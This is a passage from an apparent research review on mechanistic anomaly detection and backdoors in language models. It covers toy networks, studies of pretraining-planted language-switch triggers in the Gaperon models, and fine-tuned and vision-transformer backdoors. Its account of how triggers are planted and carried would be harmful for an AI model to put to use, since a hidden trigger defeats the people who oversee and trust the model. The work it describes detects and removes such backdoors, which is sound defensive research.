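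### Shared dependence on weights

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) measure how similar two inputs are for a network by asking how the output on one would change if we adjusted the weights to change the output on the other. They argue that comparing the outputs themselves tells us little, because "a same output might be obtained for different reasons".

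Suppose we want to raise the output on French text by 0.1. In either network, the smallest adjustment that does this adds about 0.05 to both $p$ and $w$, since $1.05 \times 1.05 \approx 1.1$. In network A, this also raises the output on the trigger to 1.05, because the trigger uses $w$ too. In network B, the output on the trigger stays at 1.

The general version uses *gradients*. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output on input $x$ changes as each weight changes. Charpiat and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

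$$\cos = \frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert \, \lVert \nabla f(x')\rVert}$$

With the weights of network A in the order $p, a, w$, the gradient is $(1, 0, 1)$ for French text and $(0, 1, 1)$ for the trigger. Their product is 1 and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the cosine is 1/2. For network B, in the order $p, w, a, v$, the gradients are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and the cosine is 0. (English text without the trigger has no cosine with anything, because its gradient is zero in both networks.)

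For these networks, the size of a positive cosine, such as the 1/2 for network A, depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double $p$ and $a$ in network A and halve $w$, the network has the same wiring and still computes $n + t$, but the gradients become $(0.5, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 0.5, 2)$, and the cosine rises to 0.94. If we halve $p$ and $a$ and double $w$, it falls to 0.06. Network B stays at 0 however we rescale it, so a zero reliably indicates separate weights in these networks. Charpiat and colleagues mention a modified gradient, called the natural gradient, that would remove the dependence on scale. Keenan and colleagues use a related measure that takes the gradients of the loss instead of the output and weights them by the loss's curvature on trusted inputs.

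### Explained variance

ARC's test flags both networks, by the same calculation. The mean output on the trusted set is 0.5. Only $n$ varies there, so the normal explanation is just that $f$ rises and falls with $n$. On the new input $n$ is 0, which predicts an output 0.5 below the mean. The actual output is 1, which is 0.5 above the mean. The entire error of 1 comes from the trigger, which contributed nothing to the variation on the trusted set.

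The test separates the two networks only if we start the explanation later in the computation. Suppose we take the hidden layer as given and ask whether it leads to the output in the normal way. In network A the output normally follows $h$. On the new input $h$ is 1, which predicts an output 0.5 above the mean, as observed, so network A now passes. In network B the output normally follows $pn$, which is now 0, so the prediction is again 0.5 below the mean and network B still fails.

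ARC's two-sensor method should split the networks the same way. Suppose the sensors are the scores of two French words. In network A, both scores depend on $h$, whether French text or the trigger set it. In network B, the trigger raises both scores through a unit that never raised them together on the trusted set.

### The same network with a different trusted set

So far the trusted set has contained no triggers. Suppose some of its inputs now contain the trigger phrase, with equal chances of French and English text before it, and the network is unchanged. The mean output rises. If a share $q$ of the trusted inputs contain the trigger, it contributes $q(1-q)$ to the variance of the output, while French context still contributes 0.25.

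To decide whether the trigger counts as a normal reason, we can use ARC's tolerance $\varepsilon$, the share of the behaviour that a plausibly good explanation may leave out. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the results for the new input are as follows, and they are the same for networks A and B:

| Trusted inputs with the trigger | Share of variance due to the trigger | ARC's test | Distance of the trigger signal from its trusted mean |
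|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Flags the input | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | Flags the input | 31.6 standard deviations |
| 1% | 3.8% | Does not flag it | 9.9 standard deviations |
| 10% | 26.5% | Does not flag it | 3.0 standard deviations |

The result of ARC's test changes when about one input in 400 is triggered. Below that rate, an explanation that leaves out the trigger still covers 99% of the variance, so the test can use that explanation and detect that it fails on the new input. Above that rate, every explanation good enough for the test to use has to include the trigger. When 1% of inputs are triggered, ARC's test classifies the trigger as normal, but a detector on the trigger signal still measures a value almost ten standard deviations from the mean.

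Keenan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on an image classifier with a backdoor. Their detector compares each new image with a trusted set, and they deliberately put triggered images into that set. They kept the classifier and the backdoored test images the same throughout. The detector's AUROC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set and fell to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger. The AUROC of a version that groups images by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The scores barely changed when the 5% contained a different trigger. AUROC declines gradually because the detector averages over many trusted images, whereas ARC's test has a cut-off.

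### Whether machinery is shared and whether a reason is new

The toy networks show that "Is this a different mechanism?" combines two questions. The first is whether the trigger uses machinery that ordinary behaviour also uses. Networks A and B differ in this respect regardless of which trusted set is chosen. The second is whether the trigger is a new reason for the output, and the answer depends on the trusted set.

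Knowing whether the trigger is a new reason doesn't settle whether it uses shared machinery, or vice versa. In network A with a clean trusted set, the trigger is a new reason that works through a shared readout. In network B with triggers in 10% of the trusted inputs, it is a familiar reason with its own pathway. Component overlap and the gradient cosine give evidence about whether machinery is shared, and ARC's test gives evidence about whether the reason is new. The result of the test for unusual activations depends on both, because the test compares the input with a trusted set but can only detect differences visible at the chosen unit.

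This matters for the Latin phrase in the Gaperon models. Someone might use a random sample of the training text as the trusted set because they define the model's behaviour there as normal. The phrase would then technically be part of normal behaviour, but it would almost certainly be too rare in the sample to count as a normal reason at a tolerance of 1%. If the trusted set were built from the planted passages instead, the same switch to French would count as normal.

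### Is the answer a fact about the model?

If the answer depends on a dataset that somebody chose, it is hard to see how it can be a fact about the model. Two teams could study the same weights and input, and one could call the mechanism anomalous while the other called it normal, without either making a mistake. Worse, a team that wanted a particular answer could choose its trusted set to get it. ARC recognises that while the meaning of "distinct mechanisms" stays vague, people similarly risk "gerrymandering categories to avoid engaging with an example".

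The reply is that mechanistic anomaly detection is only meant to detect whether a model has departed from behaviour we trust. Xu told Filan on AXRP that he wants some guarantee that a system in new situations uses the same kinds of reasoning as it did in familiar ones, so his aim already includes a reference to the familiar situations. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines the task so that behaviour on the trusted inputs is normal "by assumption". On this view, the two teams disagree about what to trust, not about how the network works, and they would get the same answer if they agreed on a trusted set, a tolerance and a method of explanation.

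This reply works for anyone who wants an alarm, because an operator who has never checked how a model behaves on the trigger should want to be alerted to it, whether or not the trigger has its own circuit. But accepting the reply means the alarm can't be used to show that the model contains a separate mechanism, since it goes off for both toy networks.

It also assumes that the teams have a method of explanation to agree on, but they don't have one for large models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former ARC researcher describes a disagreement with colleagues over how often harmless novelty would set off false alarms. The researcher then questions whether the disagreement was real, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

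Component counts also depend on the choice of dataset. In the toy networks we can read the paths off the formula, but in a language model researchers find a circuit by running the model on examples, and different examples give different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject. Their most important links had an average Jaccard overlap between 0.30 and 0.66. Network A's overlap of 1/3 falls within that range, so in a real model the same overlap might mean either that two behaviours share only a readout or that the researcher worded one task in two ways.

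### What the toy networks leave out

The toy networks are linear, so their output is the sum of a separate contribution from each cause, but real networks are nonlinear. Suppose the output were the larger of $n$ and $t$ instead of their sum. With French text and the trigger both present, the output would be 1, and removing either one would leave it at 1. It would then be unclear which one caused the network to produce French.

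A similar difficulty came up in the comments on Jenner's post, where a reader suggested testing detectors on prompts containing a string optimised to make a model answer "170" to any sum. The person who replied agreed that such prompts should be detectable, but said that when the string produces a correct answer, it may be hard to know how much the unusual mechanism is involved.

Real networks can also store more signals than they have neurons by representing each signal as a pattern across many neurons. This is called *superposition*, and it makes overlap harder to interpret. For example, suppose French context adds 1 to each of two neurons, while the trigger adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both signals use both neurons, so they overlap completely. A later layer can still separate them, because the sum of the two neurons depends only on French context and their difference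 depends only on the trigger.

Even in network A, the overlap depends on what we count. It is 1/3 if we count weights but 1 if we count hidden units, because both signals pass through $h$, the only hidden unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared the circuits for six tasks in several language models. In the Gemma-2 models, one method of finding circuits gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between any two tasks when it counted components larger than neurons. At that level, the circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who received something in a sentence were identical. With neurons as the unit, only one pair of tasks had circuits that overlapped by more than 0.19 in any model. A researcher could use the first figures to argue that the model has one general mechanism, or the second to argue that it has a separate one for nearly every task.

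Finally, each signal in the toy networks has exactly one path to the output, whereas a language model may have several circuits that can do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of circuits that perform the same task in the same model but have only 4% to 6% of their links in common. The pairs had 49% to 67% of their components in common, but some of that overlap is expected by chance. In the task of working out who received something, the two circuits contained 68% and 73% of all the components and overlapped by 64%, while two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. A low overlap between the links used by a trigger and those used by ordinary French would therefore not show that the trigger has its own mechanism, because two circuits for ordinary French might overlap just as little.

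## What was found inside models whose trigger was planted in pretraining?

Between February and September 2026, the same five researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, published three studies of what the planted triggers do inside the Gaperon models. The models learned their triggers during *pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which they also learned French. In most other research on backdoors, researchers add the trigger later by *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on a finished model.

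The models also have a second trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", which makes them continue English text in German. French is a large part of their training text, but German is less than 1% of it.

Two of the studies seem to contradict each other. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers form no new circuits and instead take over parts of the model that already handle language. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the French trigger's signal crosses the middle layers in a form that tools for recognising French can't detect.

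### Heads that the triggers share with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues worked with the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. They took 1,000 English web passages newer than the models' training text and split each into a 20- to 100-word context and a continuation. Another language model then translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

To find the attention heads that matter for the French trigger, the researchers gave the model an English context followed by either the real trigger phrase or a fake one. One head at a time, they copied the head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French continuation. To find the heads that matter for ordinary French, they left out the Latin phrases and compared French contexts with English ones. They then compared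 the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment.

The Jaccard indices were between 0.18 and 0.43. If two lists of ten have $s$ heads in common, they contain $20 - s$ different heads in total, so the index is

$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}, \qquad \frac{3}{17} \approx 0.18, \qquad \frac{6}{14} \approx 0.43.$$

A trigger and its target language share between three and six of their ten most important heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger shares five with ordinary French, and the German trigger shares six with ordinary German.

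This overlap is far larger than chance would produce. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and the probability of sharing five or more is below one in a million. That calculation assumes all heads are equally likely to make the list, but the trigger heads lie mostly in the upper third of the network. Two random lists drawn only from that third would still share only 0.3 heads on average.

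Still, much of each list differs. In the same model, some pairs of ordinary languages share as many as eight heads. The French trigger shares five heads with the German trigger, as many as it shares with ordinary French. The overlap between the two triggers grows with model size, from three heads to five to six.

The models have no trigger for Italian or Spanish, yet much the same heads matter most for texts in both languages. This suggests that the heads help determine the output language in general, and that they didn't get this role from the trigger passages.

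A head can also appear on both lists without doing exactly the same thing in both cases. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.37 for French in the 8-billion-parameter model and ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 for other models and languages. It was closer to zero when they compared French with German. The head's output after the French trigger therefore resembles its output after French text, but only loosely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

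Their ablations give the most direct evidence of sharing, but only for German. They removed the heads that appear in both lists and measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For German, removing these heads raised perplexity more than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German contexts. The difference ranged from about 0.2 to 50 across the models. For French, removing the shared heads made almost no difference in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they developed redundant ways of producing it, which compensate for the missing heads.

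The German result is what one would expect if the trigger and ordinary German depend on the same heads. The French result isn't very informative, because heads that can be removed without harming either behaviour may not be important to either. The Jaccard index can't show how important the heads are, because it gives the first and tenth heads on a list the same weight, however different their effects. The length of the list is also a judgement. Lasnier and colleagues chose ten because at most ten heads stood out in their experiments, and they note that another number might suit some model sizes better.

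### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, using 100 prompts for most experiments. They also tried the German trigger, but the results were too noisy to interpret.

They first looked for where the model recognises the phrase. In runs where noise had replaced the phrase, they restored the original residual stream at its last token, one layer at a time. This had little effect in the earliest layers, because that position didn't yet contain information about the other eight tokens. The recovery of French output rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine positions instead, French returned almost completely from the first layer onwards. Attention heads therefore combine the tokens at the last position in layers 3 to 7.

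The effect is spread across many heads. No single head recovered more than about 3% of it, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. The same heads had almost no effect when the nine tokens appeared in scrambled order.

When the model appears to recognise the trigger depends on how researchers corrupt the phrase. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the phrase was replaced with random noise, but 47% when it was replaced with common English words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise leaves the heads in layers 4 to 7 with meaningless input from the other positions, so they can't finish combining the tokens. Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin phrases, which also keep the input coherent, and found that the trigger signal forms in the first 7.5% to 12.5% of this model's layers, or roughly layers 2 to 4. Much of the recognition therefore probably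 happens earlier than the noise experiment suggests. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results with noise and common words agree to within about three percentage points.

After recognition, the signal stays at the last position. Overwriting that position at any single layer stopped the switch, so the signal has no second route through the other positions. Overwriting it with English words removed about 95% of the effect. Noise removed more than 100%, because it pushed the output even further from French than spoiling the phrase did. Most of the layers the signal crosses don't seem to strengthen it, since no MLP between layers 5 and 30 made a positive contribution.

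For most of this stretch, linear probes trained to separate French from English classify the text as English. The effect is clearest in layers 17 to 26, and the probes classify the text as French again only at the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues think the signal therefore travels in a *subspace* (a set of directions) orthogonal to the direction that distinguishes French from English. A defence that looked for French in the middle layers would miss the signal.

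They also report a difficulty with this interpretation. They computed the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, which gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems best hidden, the natural French direction is poorly defined. They write that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to", and they base their account mainly on the interventions.

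The probe results are also ambiguous because, in the sentences used to train the probes, the preceding text and the next word are always in the same language, so a probe could have learned to recognise either one. On a triggered prompt, the text before the trigger phrase is English and the next word is French. A probe that had learned to recognise the language of the preceding text would be right to output "English" here. Running the probes on ordinary requests to translate English into French would test this, since those prompts have the same combination. If the probes classified them as English too, the trigger's signal would look much less unusual.

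The readout happens mostly in the last layer, whose MLP recovered about 62% of the effect on its own. Attention in layer 17 contributed the next most, about 22%, but this varied greatly between prompts, and its role is unclear. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger's tokens only in the late layers, nothing changed, but the signal weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17. Some information about the phrase may therefore reach the last position as late as layer 17, but removing that layer's attention output didn't suppress the trigger enough to confirm this.

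Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, but their evidence is indirect. They used ordinary French prompts only as a geometric reference, so they didn't measure how much the last MLP contributes when the text has been French from the start. They also didn't measure at scale how much overwriting the last position to stop the trigger degrades ordinary French. In the outputs they inspected, overwriting it sometimes produced nonsense.

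### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Antoun and colleagues looked for a more precise way to stop a trigger than overwriting a whole position. They trained sparse autoencoders at different points in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models to find out whether the features that detect the trigger also control the switch.

They scored detection by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. A feature scores 1 only if it is active on every triggered prompt and on no control prompt. To measure features' control over the behaviour, they steered them on 100 English prompts and ablated them on the same prompts with the trigger added.

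The clearest comparison comes from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Antoun and colleagues trained these autoencoders on data in which they had raised the share of examples with a trigger from about 0.02% to 1%. The table gives the best result from several autoencoders in each case. *Steering* is the share of untriggered prompts that switched language, and *drop* is the fall in the share of triggered prompts that switched language.

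| Location of the features | French F1 | French steering | French drop | German F1 | German steering | German drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three locations contain near-perfect detectors, but only the residual stream contains features that can be used to control the behaviour. When one residual-stream autoencoder rebuilt the activations with nothing removed, the model switched to French on 82% of triggered prompts. Ablating the selected features in the same autoencoder reduced this to 3%.

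Layer 15's position helps explain this gap. The residual stream already contains the trigger signal by then, so removing one layer's attention or MLP output leaves the signal in place. Such features may only respond to a signal that is on its way to the last layer. An attention feature in the layers where trigger recognition happens might have more influence.

Ablating features can greatly reduce German output even at a layer with no good German detector. At layer 12 of the 1-billion-parameter model, the best detector had an F1 of 0.25, but ablating features there reduced German output by 86 percentage points. At layer 8, the best detector had an F1 of 0.85, but ablation reduced German output by at most 4 points.

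The steering result for French is less reliable than the ablation result. Antoun and colleagues trained four residual-stream autoencoders at layer 15 with the extra triggers. With two of them, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions was enough to stop the switch to French, so the team couldn't test ablation. With another, ablation gave a drop of 0.61, but the steering rate was only 0.04. In a separate series that covered nearly every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, French steering peaked at 0.54, in layer 22. The confidence interval for the headline steering rate, 0.81 to 0.94, doesn't account for choosing the best result from many.

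The best detectors are highly selective. In the autoencoder that gave the best French steering, the top feature was active on all 5,000 triggered prompts and had a precision of 0.998, which means about ten false alarms on the controls. These included 100,000 samples of the models' training mixture and 10,000 translation requests, but no fake Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the feature responds to this phrase in particular or to similar Latin in general.

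The same feature was also the top detector for the German trigger. Such sharing was common in the 8-billion-parameter model. In 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare, at least one feature detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such feature in the 10 layers they could compare.

A shared feature might also explain why steering worked so much better for French. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German for a single vector to produce it. But a single vector can produce German. When they trained autoencoders on text with all the triggers removed, one feature steered untriggered prompts into German 93% of the time, and French reached 91%. If the feature that detects both triggers is also the one used to steer toward both languages, removing it would stop both switches, but adding it could produce only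 one language. The model would then need another signal to distinguish the two trigger phrases. The results for that autoencoder fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

The autoencoders trained without triggers learned their features from ordinary text, so a feature that matters for the trigger probably has some other use. At layer 15, the autoencoder's reconstructed activations disrupted the switch too much for an ablation test. At layer 26, ablating features reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. This suggests that by layer 26, a large part of each switch depends on features that the model also uses without a trigger.

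At the last layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations on the test data came from those prompts. It mainly raised the scores of common French words. Steering with features from this layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them didn't reduce triggered French, which went from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

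### How both conclusions can be right

The two seemingly conflicting conclusions are mostly about different layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, but the model has finished recognising the trigger by layer 7. The overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found therefore occurs after recognition, and is compatible with a recognition stage that ordinary French doesn't use.

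The conclusions also rest partly on different triggers. The ablations that show shared heads worked for German in all three models, but for French only in the smallest. The detailed path through the 8-billion-parameter model, including the stretch where probes classify the text as English, is known only for French. The studies concern the same family of models, but this does not establish that either trigger has both properties.

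The evidence tentatively suggests that the French switch is specific to the trigger in the early layers and becomes more like ordinary French in later ones. Recognition looks specific because real and fake Latin phrases have very different effects, although the two triggers seem to share part of the recognition process in the larger models. The individual heads involved may well have other functions too, but no one has measured what they contribute on ordinary text.

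The mechanism that carries the trigger signal looks partly specific to the trigger. At layer 15, a feature that barely activates on ordinary text detects the trigger, while at layer 26, features learned from ordinary text affect the switch. The probe results also support this, but more weakly, because the probes may be classifying the preceding text.

Triggered French and ordinary French appear to share a readout. The late heads overlap, the probes classify the text as French again at the last layer, and the features there are also active on ordinary text. But most of the readout happens in the last MLP, for which there is no direct comparison with ordinary French. The late heads may contribute little. In the patching experiments by Kulumba and colleagues, the last MLP and attention in layer 17 account for about 84% of the effect, which leaves about 16% for everything else, including the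 heads in layers 27 and 30.

A researcher could test the carrying stage much more directly by ablating the causal handle at layer 15 and measuring how well the model continues ordinary French. If the handle is the same feature as the near-perfect detector, the ablation should do little harm, because the feature is almost never active on ordinary text. Part of the switch could then be removed without damaging the model's French, as the separate picture predicts. Antoun and colleagues measured the effect of ablation only on triggered prompts. Most of the output after ablation was English, so the model could still write, but this doesn't show what happened to its French.

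It is also uncertain how far these findings extend beyond Gaperon. Antoun and colleagues ran early tests on Apertus, another family of models with a planted German trigger, but the released models didn't respond to it reliably. Apertus's training data contained only 50 triggered conversations, each repeated twice. Within Gaperon, autoencoders for the largest model didn't train reliably.

It matters more that the switch is harmless. Gaperon models write French all the time, so a trigger can use an ability that is always available. A harmful backdoor might trigger behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, which might require a different readout. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also take over existing circuits or require their own.

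### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Earlier work on fine-tuned models located the important components elsewhere. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. In 3% of the training paragraphs, they inserted the trigger phrase "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. After training, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its average on text without the trigger.

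Before any replacement, a toxicity classifier scored the model's output 0.29 on average with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the score with the trigger to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing modules after layer 8 had little effect. In Gaperon, by contrast, the largest single contribution comes from the MLP in the last layer.

Several differences could explain this. The behaviour was toxicity instead of a change of language, the model was much smaller, and its backdoor was weak, whereas the French trigger almost always works. The training method may also matter. When Lamparth and Reuel kept the MLP in layer 22 fixed during fine-tuning, the toxicity score fell to 0.12, but replacing that MLP after normal fine-tuning made no significant difference. They explain that fixing some weights changes what training can optimise, so the backdoor may develop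 elsewhere. Its location would then depend on which weights training could change and on what the backdoor does.

They also trained three-layer toy models on lists of positive and negative words, where one positive word served as the trigger for negative output. After the first layer, the internal states for the trigger formed a separate cluster from those for the other positive words. The backdoor needed the attention heads, but it worked even with the weights those heads had before the poisoned training. As with the French trigger, recognition of the trigger looks specific, even though some of the components involved are not specific to it.

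*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that, in other backdoored models, triggers give certain attention heads highly consistent patterns. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found differences in the attention of the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else the poisoned training changed.

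Single heads also seem much more important in some fine-tuned models. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling individual heads in critical layers reduced backdoor success by 38% to 60%, whereas no early head in Gaperon recovered more than about 3% of the effect. The measures differ, though, because backdoor success counts outputs that still show the planted behaviour, and a small change in logits can switch an output from one behaviour to the other.

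*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares clean and poisoned models by running both on text with and without the trigger. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model classifies news articles, and the trigger makes it choose the attacker's category. The effect is measured as the logit of that category minus the logit of the correct one. With a phrase as the trigger, adding the phrase to the clean model's input raised this difference by 0.5, and poisoning the weights without adding the phrase raised it by almost nothing. Doing both raised it by 18.7. Almost the entire effect therefore requires both, as expected of a working backdoor.

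They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 60 features that contributed most to the change, and compared two ways of planting the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants business articles to be classified as sports. The attacker can add the trigger to business articles and relabel them as sports (a *dirty-label* attack), or add it to real sports articles and leave their labels unchanged (a *clean-label* attack). The table gives the range across three types of trigger.

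| Behaviour of the feature | Dirty-label, out of 60 | Clean-label, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Active mainly when the poisoned model receives the trigger | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Active in normal conditions too | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Raised by poisoned weights, even without the trigger | 1–9 | 8–18 |
| Normally active, but suppressed by the trigger | 9–19 | 6–14 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that dirty-label backdoors rely mostly on isolated features, while clean-label ones rely more on features the model also uses for other purposes. If so, how a trigger is planted affects how separate its mechanism becomes. The Gaperon passages look more like the dirty-label kind, because French follows the trigger where the preceding English would make more English likely.

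Unlike the Gaperon studies, they also measured the side effects of removing a backdoor. They selected suspicious features by a separate method and set them to the values they have in a clean fine-tuned model. For the Gemma news classifier, this reduced the success rate of every attack to below 4%, while accuracy on articles without the trigger stayed between 92.6% and 94.0%, compared with 93.3% for the corresponding model without a backdoor. Even the clean-label backdoors, which use more of the normal features, could be removed with little loss of accuracy. This may be because the method returns features to their normal values instead of removing them.

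But the features in the table's first row may not be as isolated as they appear. Zeng and colleagues average each feature's activity over articles from the original category, which is business in the example above. A feature that the clean model uses for every sports article would be inactive on business articles until the trigger made the poisoned model treat one as sports. It would then appear in the first row, even though the model ordinarily uses it to recognise sports. Checking the features on real sports articles would show whether they respond only to the trigger or to sports in general. Antoun and colleagues did this kind of check for French in Gaperon, with controls that included ordinary French text and requests to translate into French.

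## Can one direction carry the whole switch?

Adding a single feature's vector made the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch from English to French on most prompts. Other researchers report stronger results, in which one direction in activation space seems to account for an entire backdoor. Even if they are right, this would not show that a trigger has no mechanism of its own, because something in the model has to set the value along that direction when the trigger appears, and something else has to respond to it.

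### A constant vector with a conditional effect

The most surprising of these results comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained a single vector to make the language model Gemma 3 12B choose a risky option when a trigger was present and a safe one otherwise. They added the vector to an MLP's output at the last token before the answer and left the model's weights unchanged. Although the vector is the same on every input, the model's choice came to depend on the trigger, with about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

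One possible explanation is that the trigger already moved the original model part of the way toward the risky option. Suppose the risky option's logit minus the safe option's is −1 with the trigger and −5 without it. Adding 3 to both differences gives +2 and −2, so the model now takes the risk only when the trigger is present.

Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on attention. At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. The weight that the last position gives to position $j$ depends on how well its own query $q$ matches the key $k_j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight is

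$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}$$

and the head copies the values into the last position in these proportions. The proposed account then has four steps:

1. The trained vector $x$ changes the residual stream at the last position by the same amount on every input.
2. In later layers, this changes the query there from $q$ to roughly $q + W_Q x$, where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix.
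3. The score of each position $j$ changes by $(W_Q x) \cdot k_j$. If the trigger token's key happens to align with $W_Q x$, the head gives the trigger more weight. Without the trigger, no key aligns and little changes.
4. The trigger token's value vector already points towards the risky answer, so copying more of it makes the model choose that answer.

For example, suppose a head gives equal weight to ten positions, so the trigger gets 10%. If the vector adds 3 to the trigger's score, the trigger's weight rises to $e^3/(e^3+9)$, or about 69%. The head now copies almost seven times as much of the trigger's value as before, although the vector itself contains no conditional rule.

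Wang and colleagues call this only a "potential explanation" and support it with one test. They ran the model with the vector added but, from a given layer onward, replaced the last token's queries with the original model's. The trigger stopped working when they replaced the queries in all layers, so the switch depends on the changed queries. This counts against the simpler explanation, because a constant shift that reached the logits directly would survive the replacement. But the test doesn't show that the new queries specifically match the trigger token, or that that token's value pointed towards risk before training.

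The backdoor vector seems to change which earlier positions the model draws on, which steering vectors don't usually do. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests or comply with them. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect across three families of models when they held all attention weights at their unsteered values. Those vectors therefore act mainly through the attention values and the MLPs, adding content that later layers pass on. The backdoor vector is also present on every input, so it can't be the value that the trigger sets. A single direction captures what training added to the model, but the signal that distinguishes triggered from untriggered inputs still has to come through attention.

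The result is also limited in scope. The held-out task tested whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, and its accuracy there was lower than the original model's. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, failed too, so the failure isn't specific to constant vectors. On the other tasks, Wang and colleagues found that LoRA's additions lay almost entirely along one direction, but they didn't publish that comparison for the backdoor task. So a constant vector can plant a backdoor, but we don't know whether ordinary fine-tuning plants one in this way.

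### Backdoor directions in image classifiers

A more direct approach is to measure what the trigger adds to the activations. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers that output a class chosen by the attacker when the trigger is present. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra *class token* collects information from the patches, and its final state determines the predicted class.

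They took $N$ images $x$ and made a copy $x_t$ of each with the trigger added. The backdoor direction at layer $l$ is the average difference in activations:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left( x_t^l - x^l \right)$$

They then intervened in 33 models whose triggers succeeded at least 90% of the time. Besides adding and subtracting the direction, they edited the weights so that no layer could write along it. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream becomes

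$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\, \hat r^{\top} W$$

This *projects out* the direction by subtracting exactly the part of each output that lies along $\hat r$.

| Intervention | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction at all tokens | Clean images given the attacker's class | – | 93.7% |
| Add it at the class token only | Clean images given the attacker's class | – | 67.6% |
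| Subtract it at all tokens | Triggered images classified correctly | 2.1% | 53.8% |
| Project it out of the weights | Triggered images given the attacker's class | 97.7% | 6.7% |
| Project it out of the weights | Clean images classified correctly | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Projecting out the direction reduced the success rate of every attack except one to below 5%. The exception blends a faint pattern into images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

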